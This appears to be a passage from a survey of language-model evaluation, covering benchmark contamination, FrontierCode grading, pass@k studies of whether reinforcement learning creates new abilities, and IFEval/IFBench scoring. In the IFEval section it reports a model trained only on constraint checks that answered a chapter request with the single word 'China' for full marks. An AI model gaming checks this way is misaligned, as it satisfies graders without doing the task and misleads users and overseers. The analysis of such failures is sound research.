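Models can still pass such problems if they have seen the answers. OpenAI found that, for some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fixes or exact wording from the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that did not appear in the task and the later software version that introduced it. This is contamination with the test data itself, which is more serious than practice on the test task. A higher score may therefore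 reflect better memory of the projects. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead count a model's change to a project as a success if the project's maintainers would accept it. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and marking criteria, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

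The criteria fall into two groups. Blockers are faults for which a maintainer would refuse the change. Failing any blocker gives a score of zero. If the change clears them all, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including lesser points such as readability. Several methods feed into the result:

- Ordinary tests check that the new code works, and a language model can adapt them if a valid solution uses different names.
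- The grading system runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they have to fail. A test that passes there has not captured the problem.
- Limits on files and changed lines catch unnecessary edits.
- A model judge grades qualities such as style and design against written instructions.

One task, which required sending all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, shows how far this goes beyond correctness. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way, but the change failed because a blocker required the whole message to go through the function. The maintainers' requirement is sensible because a later change to `LOG_WARNING()` could split the message in two. But the failure concerns what a good programmer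 would prefer, and running the current program would not expose it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses the same method but is harder. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the prompt leaves unstated but a model should infer. If a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the model should fix both.

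| Model | Score on version 1.1 (%) | Points lost | Score on version 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 10.5 | 42.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 19.0 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 21.2 | 26.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 26.5 | 17.7 |

The gap between the first and last of these models grew from about 10 points to 28. Cognition presents this as separating the models' capabilities more clearly. But the tasks, their size and the criteria all changed at once, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the weaker models wrote more faulty code or more often missed what the maintainers wanted.

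A FrontierCode score reflects capability, expert preferences, and faithfulness to what the user intended. Expert preferences are a better guide than the votes of hurried readers, and the combination is reasonable for someone who wants usable code. It is less useful for finding out what finetuning changed. The prompts are deliberately brief, so a model may fail because it cannot write the required code or because it did not infer that the user wanted it. Running the same tasks again with every requirement spelled out would help to separate these causes, since a model that failed the first time but passed the second could already write the code.

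## Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code: new ability or easier access

An ordinary accuracy score can't show whether training gave a model a new ability or easier access to an old one. A model that solved a problem once in twenty tries before training and solves it every time afterward has become much more useful, but it already had the ability. To separate the two cases, researchers give the original model many attempts at each problem.

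### Pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves problem i with probability p_i on each independent attempt, its expected score on N problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any one attempt. It scores 5% with one attempt per problem and about 96% with 64. A trained model that always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest scores 70% with any number of attempts. The base model overtakes it at about 24 attempts.

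Researchers can't observe p_i directly. They draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers out of 128, for example, the estimate for k = 64 is 75%.

A high pass@k helps a user only if something can pick out the correct answer. Software tests can do this for code, but a student gains little from 64 different answers to a mathematics problem. Lucky guesses also raise pass@k. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

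### Base models with hundreds of attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they mostly used trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 released by other groups, and gave each model and its base the same prompts. The trained models led when k was small, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

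They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it along the way:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
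| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On unseen Omni-MATH problems, the single-attempt score nearly tripled after training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by five points. Training seems to have made the model more reliable on some problems and unable to solve others within 256 attempts. Results on individual problems are consistent with this. On AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of 51 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

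Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve. Their figures provide stronger evidence that base models catch up with trained models than that they overtake them everywhere. In their comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms on MATH500, all the trained models scored between 96.4 and 97.4 at k = 256, slightly above the base model's 96.2. These leads are too small to show that training added an ability, and MATH500 leaves little room to show one because the base model could already solve almost every problem in it.

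To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of six. But this kind of checking is difficult. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct is for a problem about which of four things a town's residents own. Its final method is right, but it reaches the correct answer, 73, partly by luck, because two arithmetic mistakes cancel out. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805 instead of 905.

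The team also measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's solutions, and found them about as predictable as the base model's own more likely solutions. This suggests that training favours solutions the base model already tends to write, although the test covered only two problems.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finetuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, beat its base model at every k. Unlike reinforcement learning, imitating a stronger model extended what the model could solve in this comparison. The usual view that SFT only imitates while reinforcement learning discovers is therefore unreliable.

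However, Yue and colleagues stopped their own run at 450 steps, compared with 2,300 for Olmo 3, and they leave open whether a model trained for longer could eventually overtake the base model.

### Accessible support and exponential reweighting

Li and Liu define a base model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. They include the limit because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability, however tiny, so in a strict mathematical sense a base model can already produce any answer. They use this set to distinguish elicitation, which changes probabilities within it, from creation, which enlarges it.

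The reweighting formula from RLHF shows how dramatic elicitation can look. To derive it for a fixed prompt, we look for the probabilities p(y) that maximise

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where the probabilities must add up to one. To enforce that condition, we add a Lagrange multiplier λ and set the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right]-\lambda=0$$

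Solving for p(y) gives p_ref(y)e^{r(y)/β} times a constant that is the same for every answer. The constant cancels when we compare two answers a and b:

$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{[r(a)-r(b)]/\beta}$$

Suppose a model checks its work in 1% of its answers, and those answers earn a reward 1 higher than the rest. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a check by e⁵, or about 148. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 1.5:1, so the model now checks its work in about 60% of its answers. A user would see a new habit, but the model could already check its work before training. If it had done so in only one in a billion answers, the same training would have raised the rate to only about one in seven million.

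Li and Liu distinguish behaviours by how hard they are to reach. Some appear in ordinary use, and others are rare but turn up in a large enough sample. Training can make both kinds more common by reweighting the outputs a model already produces. A third kind requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, which ordinary sampling almost never completes. Reaching these behaviours takes additional methods, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for individual steps, or tools. Behaviours beyond these require new information or a better base model.

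The derivation describes an ideal result under a KL penalty, but many RLVR runs, including those of Yue and colleagues, use no penalty. Without one, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring answer, however unlikely it was at the start, and the practical limit is whether sampling finds that answer. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts contains a correct answer about 8% of the time. At one in 10,000, fewer than one group in a thousand contains a correct answer, so the model almost never gets a success to learn from.

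Because the definition includes a budget, the same training run can count as creation for a researcher who sampled 100 answers before training and as elicitation for one who sampled 10,000. This is a weakness, but it also means that anyone who claims a new ability must state how thoroughly they searched for it before training.

### Problems solved only after training

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning can make problems solvable that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites *ProRL* as evidence against Yue's conclusion. On ordinary mathematics, though, it is hard to know whether a seemingly new method was already in the pretraining data. Several studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using newly invented tasks.

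Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle in which certain strings of letters contract to a single letter. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and finally "a". In pretraining, the model saw chains of single steps. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce long strings to one letter and was rewarded only for a correctly laid-out answer with the right final letter. Its limit of 256 tokens was too short for the step-by-step route on the harder problems. To solve those, it had to combine steps, for example by turning "bae" straight into "a".

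Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at that level within 16 attempts. The reward did not check the intermediate steps, so the model could have used invalid shortcuts. The researchers checked every step against the rules and found that the model increasingly used valid combinations and reused the same ones across problems.

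For comparison, they finetuned another copy on its own successful answers. This copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were invalid. Finetuning on successes trains the model to copy every step of a successful answer, including bad steps that happened not to spoil the result. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in failed answers than in successful ones.

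The team repeated the main test by having Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. SFT first taught the model single steps. On problems too long to solve with single steps, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. It also correctly applied, on seven of nine circuits, a shortcut that its training had never shown or required.

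This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures out of simpler parts. But the problems are difficult mostly because of the token limit. The ordinary step-by-step method would fit with a higher limit, so the model has gained a shorter method for problems whose individual steps it already knew.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how getting better at single steps could let a model solve longer problems. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, that probability rises to 17%. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four invented algebras, such as adding the positions of three lettered rotors, and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems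 that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%.

Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they define a model as lacking an ability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. But 128 attempts are hardly exhaustive. In their five-step example, a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. With that many attempts, the same improvement would count as elicitation. The training also made Llama and Gemma worse at some single operations that they had previously done well.

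Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied ordinary mathematics problems, sampling 256 answers to each to find the limit of a model's ability. Each round, they picked ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it had just failed to solve. They briefly finetuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these, then continued with reinforcement learning on suitably hard problems. Three rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three tests, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

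The results behind that small average vary widely between models. In the published scores, ordinary RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's average pass@256 by 14 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 15. Reinforcement learning therefore did not consistently narrow or widen the range of problems the five models could solve.

The starting models had failed 538 test problems in 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable after the curriculum. The total number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, so another 38 that had been solved before must have become unsolved. The gain is still considerable, but it is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so the gain can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Second, the starting scores look too low. A DeepSeek model already trained for reasoning scored 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, below the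 17.7% of the plain Qwen2.5-7B base model, which had scored 34.5% in Yue's tests. Some test condition, perhaps a length limit or the required answer format, probably lowered the scores, and some of the improvement may come from overcoming it.

### What the starting model already has

The studies disagree partly because their setups differed. Yue's base models could already solve most of the test problems given enough attempts, so there was little left to discover. Abdulsalam and Wang chose tasks that the models almost never solved in full, though they could handle the parts. Cai added solutions from an outside source.

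Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, uses this observation to predict what reinforcement learning will do. Before training, researchers should measure how often the model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each necessary part separately. If complete solutions already appear, reinforcement learning will mainly make them more frequent. If the model can perform the parts but can't combine them, training may teach it to do so, provided that the model happens to produce a correct solution. If it can't perform the parts, it needs other training first.

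Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, with 10 wrapping round to 0. Small models received different preparation and then identical reinforcement learning. The table shows their scores on problems that combine the two operations, in percent:

| Model and preparation | Pass@1 before → after | Pass@64 before → after |
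|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, one operation | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B, both operations separately | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |

The model in the second row performed each operation perfectly on its own but solved none of the combinations. If the success rate on a long solution were simply the product of the success rates on its steps, the model would have solved nearly all of them. Choosing the next step and carrying the result forward are evidently skills too. Wang's models may have already had them from their earlier instruction training.

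Gemma improved from a test score of zero, which seems to contradict the prediction. Qu looked at the training prompts and found that Gemma had been able to solve 6 of 2,000 within 64 attempts. These rare successes were apparently enough to start the improvement. This explanation is plausible, but Qu found it only after seeing the result, and a developer relying on the test score would have predicted failure.

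The experiments use very small models on a toy task. Qu also acknowledges that they do not yet show that measuring the parts predicts anything beyond what the frequency of complete solutions predicts.

### Task complexity: counting the bits

Pass@k measures access to an ability in attempts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure it in information. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they write the length of the shortest sufficient program P as

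$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)=\min_P\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta)\ge\delta\,\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, finetuning examples or a small set of extra weights. Its length excludes the model itself and standard software libraries. The researchers also use the model to compress the text in the program. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability close to one takes almost none, so text that the model would be likely to generate itself adds very little to the program's length.

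Without adaptation, the base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. Such a short program is stronger evidence for elicitation than a small number of finetuning examples, because 545 bytes can describe a format or hold a few compressed examples but can't contain much arithmetic. On English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

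Raghavendra and colleagues argued against the superficial alignment hypothesis because scores kept rising with more finetuning data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that very high scores may need much more information even if good scores need little, so the hypothesis should always name a target score. In their experiments, Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with a program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%, and even their largest programs hardly improved on 78.4%. Most of the gain therefore required little information and the last few points required much more, which is compatible with scores that keep rising as finetuning data increases.

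No procedure can calculate the true minimum program length, so every measured length is an upper bound. A short program shows that the model needed little help, but if nobody has found one, it may still exist. The length also doesn't include the work of finding the program, which can involve many training runs and a large dataset.

Direct practice on the test tasks also weakens the finding that post-training greatly shortens the necessary program. Post-training also raised the best GSM8K score of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. But the post-training data of both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so the post-trained weights probably already contained some of the information that a base model needs from the program.

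### Instruction following without instruction tuning

Answering a request instead of continuing the text seems to need even less specific training than mathematics. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's answers without the questions. In comparisons judged by a language model, the resulting model still beat a normally finetuned copy 43.3% of the time, while the base model beat that copy 2.4% of the time.

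The researchers then finetuned the model on a single narrow task and gave it general requests:

| Finetuning data | Win rate against the normally finetuned model |
|---|---|
| School mathematics | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |

A model finetuned only on poetry could write a biography or a recipe when asked. One explanation is that the base model already connects requests with suitable answers. When Hewitt and colleagues gave the base model a request, it assigned the matching answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen good answer in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than the normally finetuned model did. But it assigned other kinds of text an even higher probability.

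Even without finetuning, the base model with three handwritten rules reached a win rate of 24.4%. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, penalise repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts.

Llama 2's pretraining data might have included instructions, which would make these results less surprising. The team therefore repeated the finetuning experiments with an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got similar results. The finetuned models' win rates are well above the base model's, but they measure preference. They show that the models gave recognisable answers to requests, not that the answers were correct or met exact requirements.

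Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a finetuned model's improvement is superficial. They kept a base model's internal layers fixed and retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final internal state into probabilities for the next token. They trained it to imitate the finished chat model, so whatever it learned came from alignment training. The results below are percentages for Llama 2:

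| Test | Size | Base model | New output layer only | Full chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| | 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| | 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| AdvBench, harmful answers | 7B | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| | 13B | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The new output layer reproduced the whole safety gain, but on average only 58% of the gain in mathematics and, by the researchers' calculation, 78% of the gain in truthfulness. A refusal depends largely on its first few words, where the output layer most closely imitated the chat model. But AdvBench, the safety test, contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also get a perfect score.

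In one mathematics example, the modified model set out a bakery bill in neat steps and multiplied every item correctly, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. The full chat model got the sum right.

Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment also involves deeper changes in reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to equate "superficial" with what an output layer can learn. This layer has about 131 million parameters in Llama 2 7B, so retraining it is not a particularly small change. When they tried the method on Olmo 3, far shorter programs scored higher on GSM8K. The missing 42% of the mathematics gain is therefore evidence that retraining the output layer alone can't produce the full improvement, but it does not show that the base model lacked the ability.

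## IFEval and IFBench: how instruction following is scored

Users often put specific constraints on an answer, such as asking for a summary in at most 100 words or a list with four bullet points. The usual test of whether a model follows such instructions is IFEval, which Google researchers Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). (They are a different group from the LIMA team, whose first author is also called Zhou.) IFEval uses only verifiable constraints, which a short program can check. These include word limits but not requests for "a funny tone", since readers may disagree about whether an answer has one.

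IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Mention a given word at least three times |
| Language | 1 | Answer only in Korean |
| Length | 4 | Use at most a given number of words |
| Content | 2 | End with a postscript |
| Format | 6 | Put the entire answer in JSON, a data format |
| Combination | 2 | Give two answers separated by six asterisks |
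| Letter case | 3 | Use capital letters only |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues built the 541 prompts in four steps. They attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple request, then used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. Next, they had a language model reword the prompts, so that a good score would not depend on one phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand. Each constraint type has its own checking program with adjustable settings, so one program can test for both "at least 400 words" and "at most 50 words".

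### Strict and loose scoring

IFEval produces four scores. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints ("instructions" in IFEval's terminology) that the model satisfies. Prompt-level accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model satisfies every constraint, is usually lower. For example, a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of three constraints meets all three only 73% of the time.

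Both scores have a strict and a loose version. Strict scoring runs the checking program on the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which can be unfair. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text prevent an exact match. Loose scoring therefore also tries edited versions of the answer, using three possible edits:

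- Remove the asterisks that mark bold or italic text.
- Remove the first line, in case it is an opening such as "Sure, here it is:".
- Remove the last line, in case it is a closing such as "Hope it helps."

Each edit can be on or off, which gives 2³ = 8 versions, including the original. If T₁ to T₈ stand for these versions, the loose result for answer a and constraint c is

$$\text{loose}(a,c)=\max_{t=1,\dots,8}\text{check}(T_t(a),c)$$

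where the check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One passing version is enough, so a loose score can never be lower than the strict one.

Suppose a test has two prompts. The first requests a sentence about tea in lowercase and without commas, and the model writes "tea was grown in china long before it reached europe." The second requests a description of Lisbon entirely in JSON that contains the word "river". The model writes "Sure, here it is:" on the first line and valid JSON containing "river" on the next.

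| Prompt | Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Lower-case letters only | Pass | Pass |
| Tea | No commas | Pass | Pass |
| Lisbon | Entire answer in JSON | Fail | Pass |
| Lisbon | Contains "river" | Pass | Pass |

Under strict scoring, the model satisfies three of the four constraints (75%) but only one of the two prompts (50%). Loose scoring removes the polite opening, which leaves valid JSON, so both loose scores are 100%. This is too generous if the output goes to a program that expects JSON, because the program will crash on the opening line, whereas a person can skip it.

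Zhou and colleagues warn that loose scoring also passes some answers that break a constraint. A 110-word answer meets a 100-word limit if removing its first line cuts at least ten words. Because the formula checks each constraint separately, two constraints can also pass on different versions of the same answer. Suppose a user wants at least 100 words, all in lower case, and the answer reaches 100 words only with its opening line, which contains the only capital letter. The full answer passes the length check and the version without that line passes the lower-case check, but no single version passes both.

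The choice of score makes a considerable difference. These are the original results, in percent, for GPT-4 and a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with the average of the four scores added:

| Model | Prompt, strict | Instruction, strict | Prompt, loose | Instruction, loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.9 | 83.6 | 79.3 | 85.4 | 81.3 |
| PaLM 2 S | 43.1 | 55.8 | 47.0 | 59.1 | 51.2 |

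Later papers report different IFEval scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses the average of all four accuracies, whereas *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives only strict prompt-level accuracy in its main text. For PaLM 2 S, the average is eight points higher than strict prompt-level accuracy, a bigger difference than many finetuning methods gain, so IFEval results are hard to compare when a paper doesn't name the metric.

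### What the score leaves out

One IFEval prompt requires the model to say who built the first artificial ice rink in fewer than 487 words. The sample answer gives John Gamgee, London and 1876, but the scoring program only counts the words, so a wrong answer under the limit would get the same score.

An answer can also pass without attempting the task. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *LIFT*, from a small Qwen model they trained with constraint checks as its only reward. The prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times. The model wrote only "China" and got full marks.

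Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, acknowledge that IFEval does not score the content of answers, but consider this acceptable because a model must meet the constraints to follow the whole prompt. That justifies counting a failed check as a real failure, but not a passed check as a success.

### Constraints that need a judge

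A simple program can't check many things users ask for, such as a friendly tone or an explanation that suits a child. Researchers use a model to judge these, and they usually ask it narrow questions rather than asking for an overall grade.

*InFoBench* (2024) introduced the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio. Its developers split each instruction into yes-or-no questions, and the score is the share that the judge answers with yes. If the instruction asks for a short, friendly letter declining an invitation, the questions might be whether the letter is short, whether it is friendly and whether it declines. *TOWER* (2024), which proposes weighting the questions differently, counts 2,250 of them for InFoBench's 500 instructions, or 4.5 per instruction. Since some questions cover content, a one-word answer would no longer get full marks.

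ComplexBench uses the same approach for 1,150 instructions written by people, with both programs and GPT-4 as judges. As Dong and colleagues describe it, its constraints can depend on each other, by forming a chain of steps or applying only under a certain condition. FollowBench instead adds one constraint at a time to an instruction, so researchers can see the difficulty at which a model starts to fail. Its constraints concern content, situation, style, format and examples.

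EIFBench, from Alibaba, is far more demanding. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EIFBENCH*, put between six and twelve instructions in each of 1,000 test items, with an average of 74 constraints per item. GPT-4o judges every constraint separately. Let S_{jk} be 1 if the answer meets constraint k of instruction j and 0 if it does not. An item has m instructions, and instruction j has c_j constraints. The two scores for the item are

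$$\text{instruction level}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\prod_{k=1}^{c_j}S_{jk}\qquad\qquad\text{constraint level}=\frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{k}S_{jk}}{\sum_{j}c_j}$$

The product equals 1 only if the answer meets every constraint of an instruction. If an item has two instructions with three constraints each, and the answer breaks one constraint, it scores 50% at the instruction level and 83% at the constraint level. (The published instruction-level formula also divides each product by c_j. With about nine constraints per instruction, that would limit a perfect model to roughly 11%, below many of the reported scores, so it is probably a mistake. The version above matches the reward that Zou and colleagues used in training.)

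The two scores can rank models in opposite orders, as these results for the plain-text items show:

| Model | Instruction level (%) | Constraint level (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.8 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5 | 76.9 |

GPT-4o met the fewest constraints of the three models but completed the most instructions. If its failures had fallen at random, it would have completed only about 2% of instructions with nine constraints each, so its failures must have been concentrated in some instructions. Qwen's failures were spread more widely. A user with eight separate jobs to finish might prefer GPT-4o's pattern. However, GPT-4o was also the judge and may have scored its own answers too generously. Hardly any answer met every constraint. On the two-person dialogues, the best models did so in only 2 of 450 items.

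### The error a judge adds

Unlike a checking program, which gives the same verdict every time, a judge model makes mistakes. Zou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of three experts and found a kappa of about 0.74 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This is good agreement, but it doesn't show whether the judge tends to be too generous or too harsh.

Goldstein and colleagues give the full counts. People labelled 305 pairs of a constraint and an answer, and found that the answer met the constraint in 227 of them. A model judge, Gemma-4-31B, then assessed the same pairs in two ways:

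| What the judge saw | Accepted, of 227 good answers | Accepted, of 78 bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt and the whole answer | 224 | 68 |
| One constraint and the text it governs | 221 | 45 |

When shown the whole answer, the judge accepted almost everything. Showing it only the relevant passage helped a lot, but it still accepted more than half of the bad answers.

A lenient judge also makes models look more alike. If a model really meets a share q of its constraints, and the judge accepts good answers at rate g and bad ones at rate b, the expected score is

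$$qg+(1-q)b$$

At the rates in the second row, g is 0.97 and b is 0.58. A model that meets 60% of its constraints scores 81%, and one that meets 90% scores 93%, so the judge reduces a 30-point gap to 12 points. These rates come from a sample that Goldstein and colleagues balanced by constraint type and by an earlier judge's verdicts, so they may differ on an ordinary set of answers.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the opposite mistake, rejecting a good answer, more common. If the judge wrongly rejects 2.6% of good answers on each constraint, as in the second row, and its mistakes are independent, an answer that meets all nine constraints in an instruction fails about 21% of the time.

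Studies also use different judges. The *TOWER* experiments used GPT-4-Turbo for InFoBench's questions, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini for FollowBench. Two published scores on the same test may therefore differ because of the judge as much as the model.

### IFBench: constraints the models had not practised

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Its list of constraints had been public since 2023, and developers had used it to make training data. The Tülu 3 team did this for its last stage of training, and Nvidia did it for Nemotron-4. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint rather than how to follow instructions in general.

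IFBench has 300 prompts with 58 new types of constraint. The requests come from unreleased WildChat conversations, and people checked that each request and constraint fit together. One constraint requires the answer to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every nth word to be in French. IFBench uses the same strict and loose scoring as IFEval. In a multi-turn variant, the model first answers the request and must then rewrite its answer to meet a constraint.

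Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 shows the gap after each stage of finetuning:

| Stage | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| RLVR | 82.4 | 28.9 |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning that they handle its constraints well but not others. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores is weak evidence for this on its own, because IFBench's constraints are also harder. The researchers deliberately looked for challenging ones, such as keeping a fixed ratio of statements to questions, which is difficult for anyone. Tülu's scores on the two benchmarks also rose together, and its last training stage added more points on IFBench than on IFEval, even though that stage included practice on IFEval's constraints.

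The DPO version met 45% of IFBench's counting constraints, 35% of its format constraints, 13% of its sentence constraints and 7% of its word constraints. These differences suggest that much of the difficulty lies in particular skills.

Better evidence of overfitting comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained models on IFEval's types of constraint but changed the numerical values. For example, a model might train with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested with limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range like this consistently scored lower than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as those trained on the test range, or better. The lower scores may only mean that training with high limits does little to teach a model to write briefly, but even then, good performance on familiar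 values did not fully carry over to new ones.

IFBench scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists xAI's Grok 4.3 first on its *IFBench Benchmark* results page with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. IFBench's constraints are public too, and its developers released another 29 for training, so a higher score may again partly reflect practice on similar tasks.

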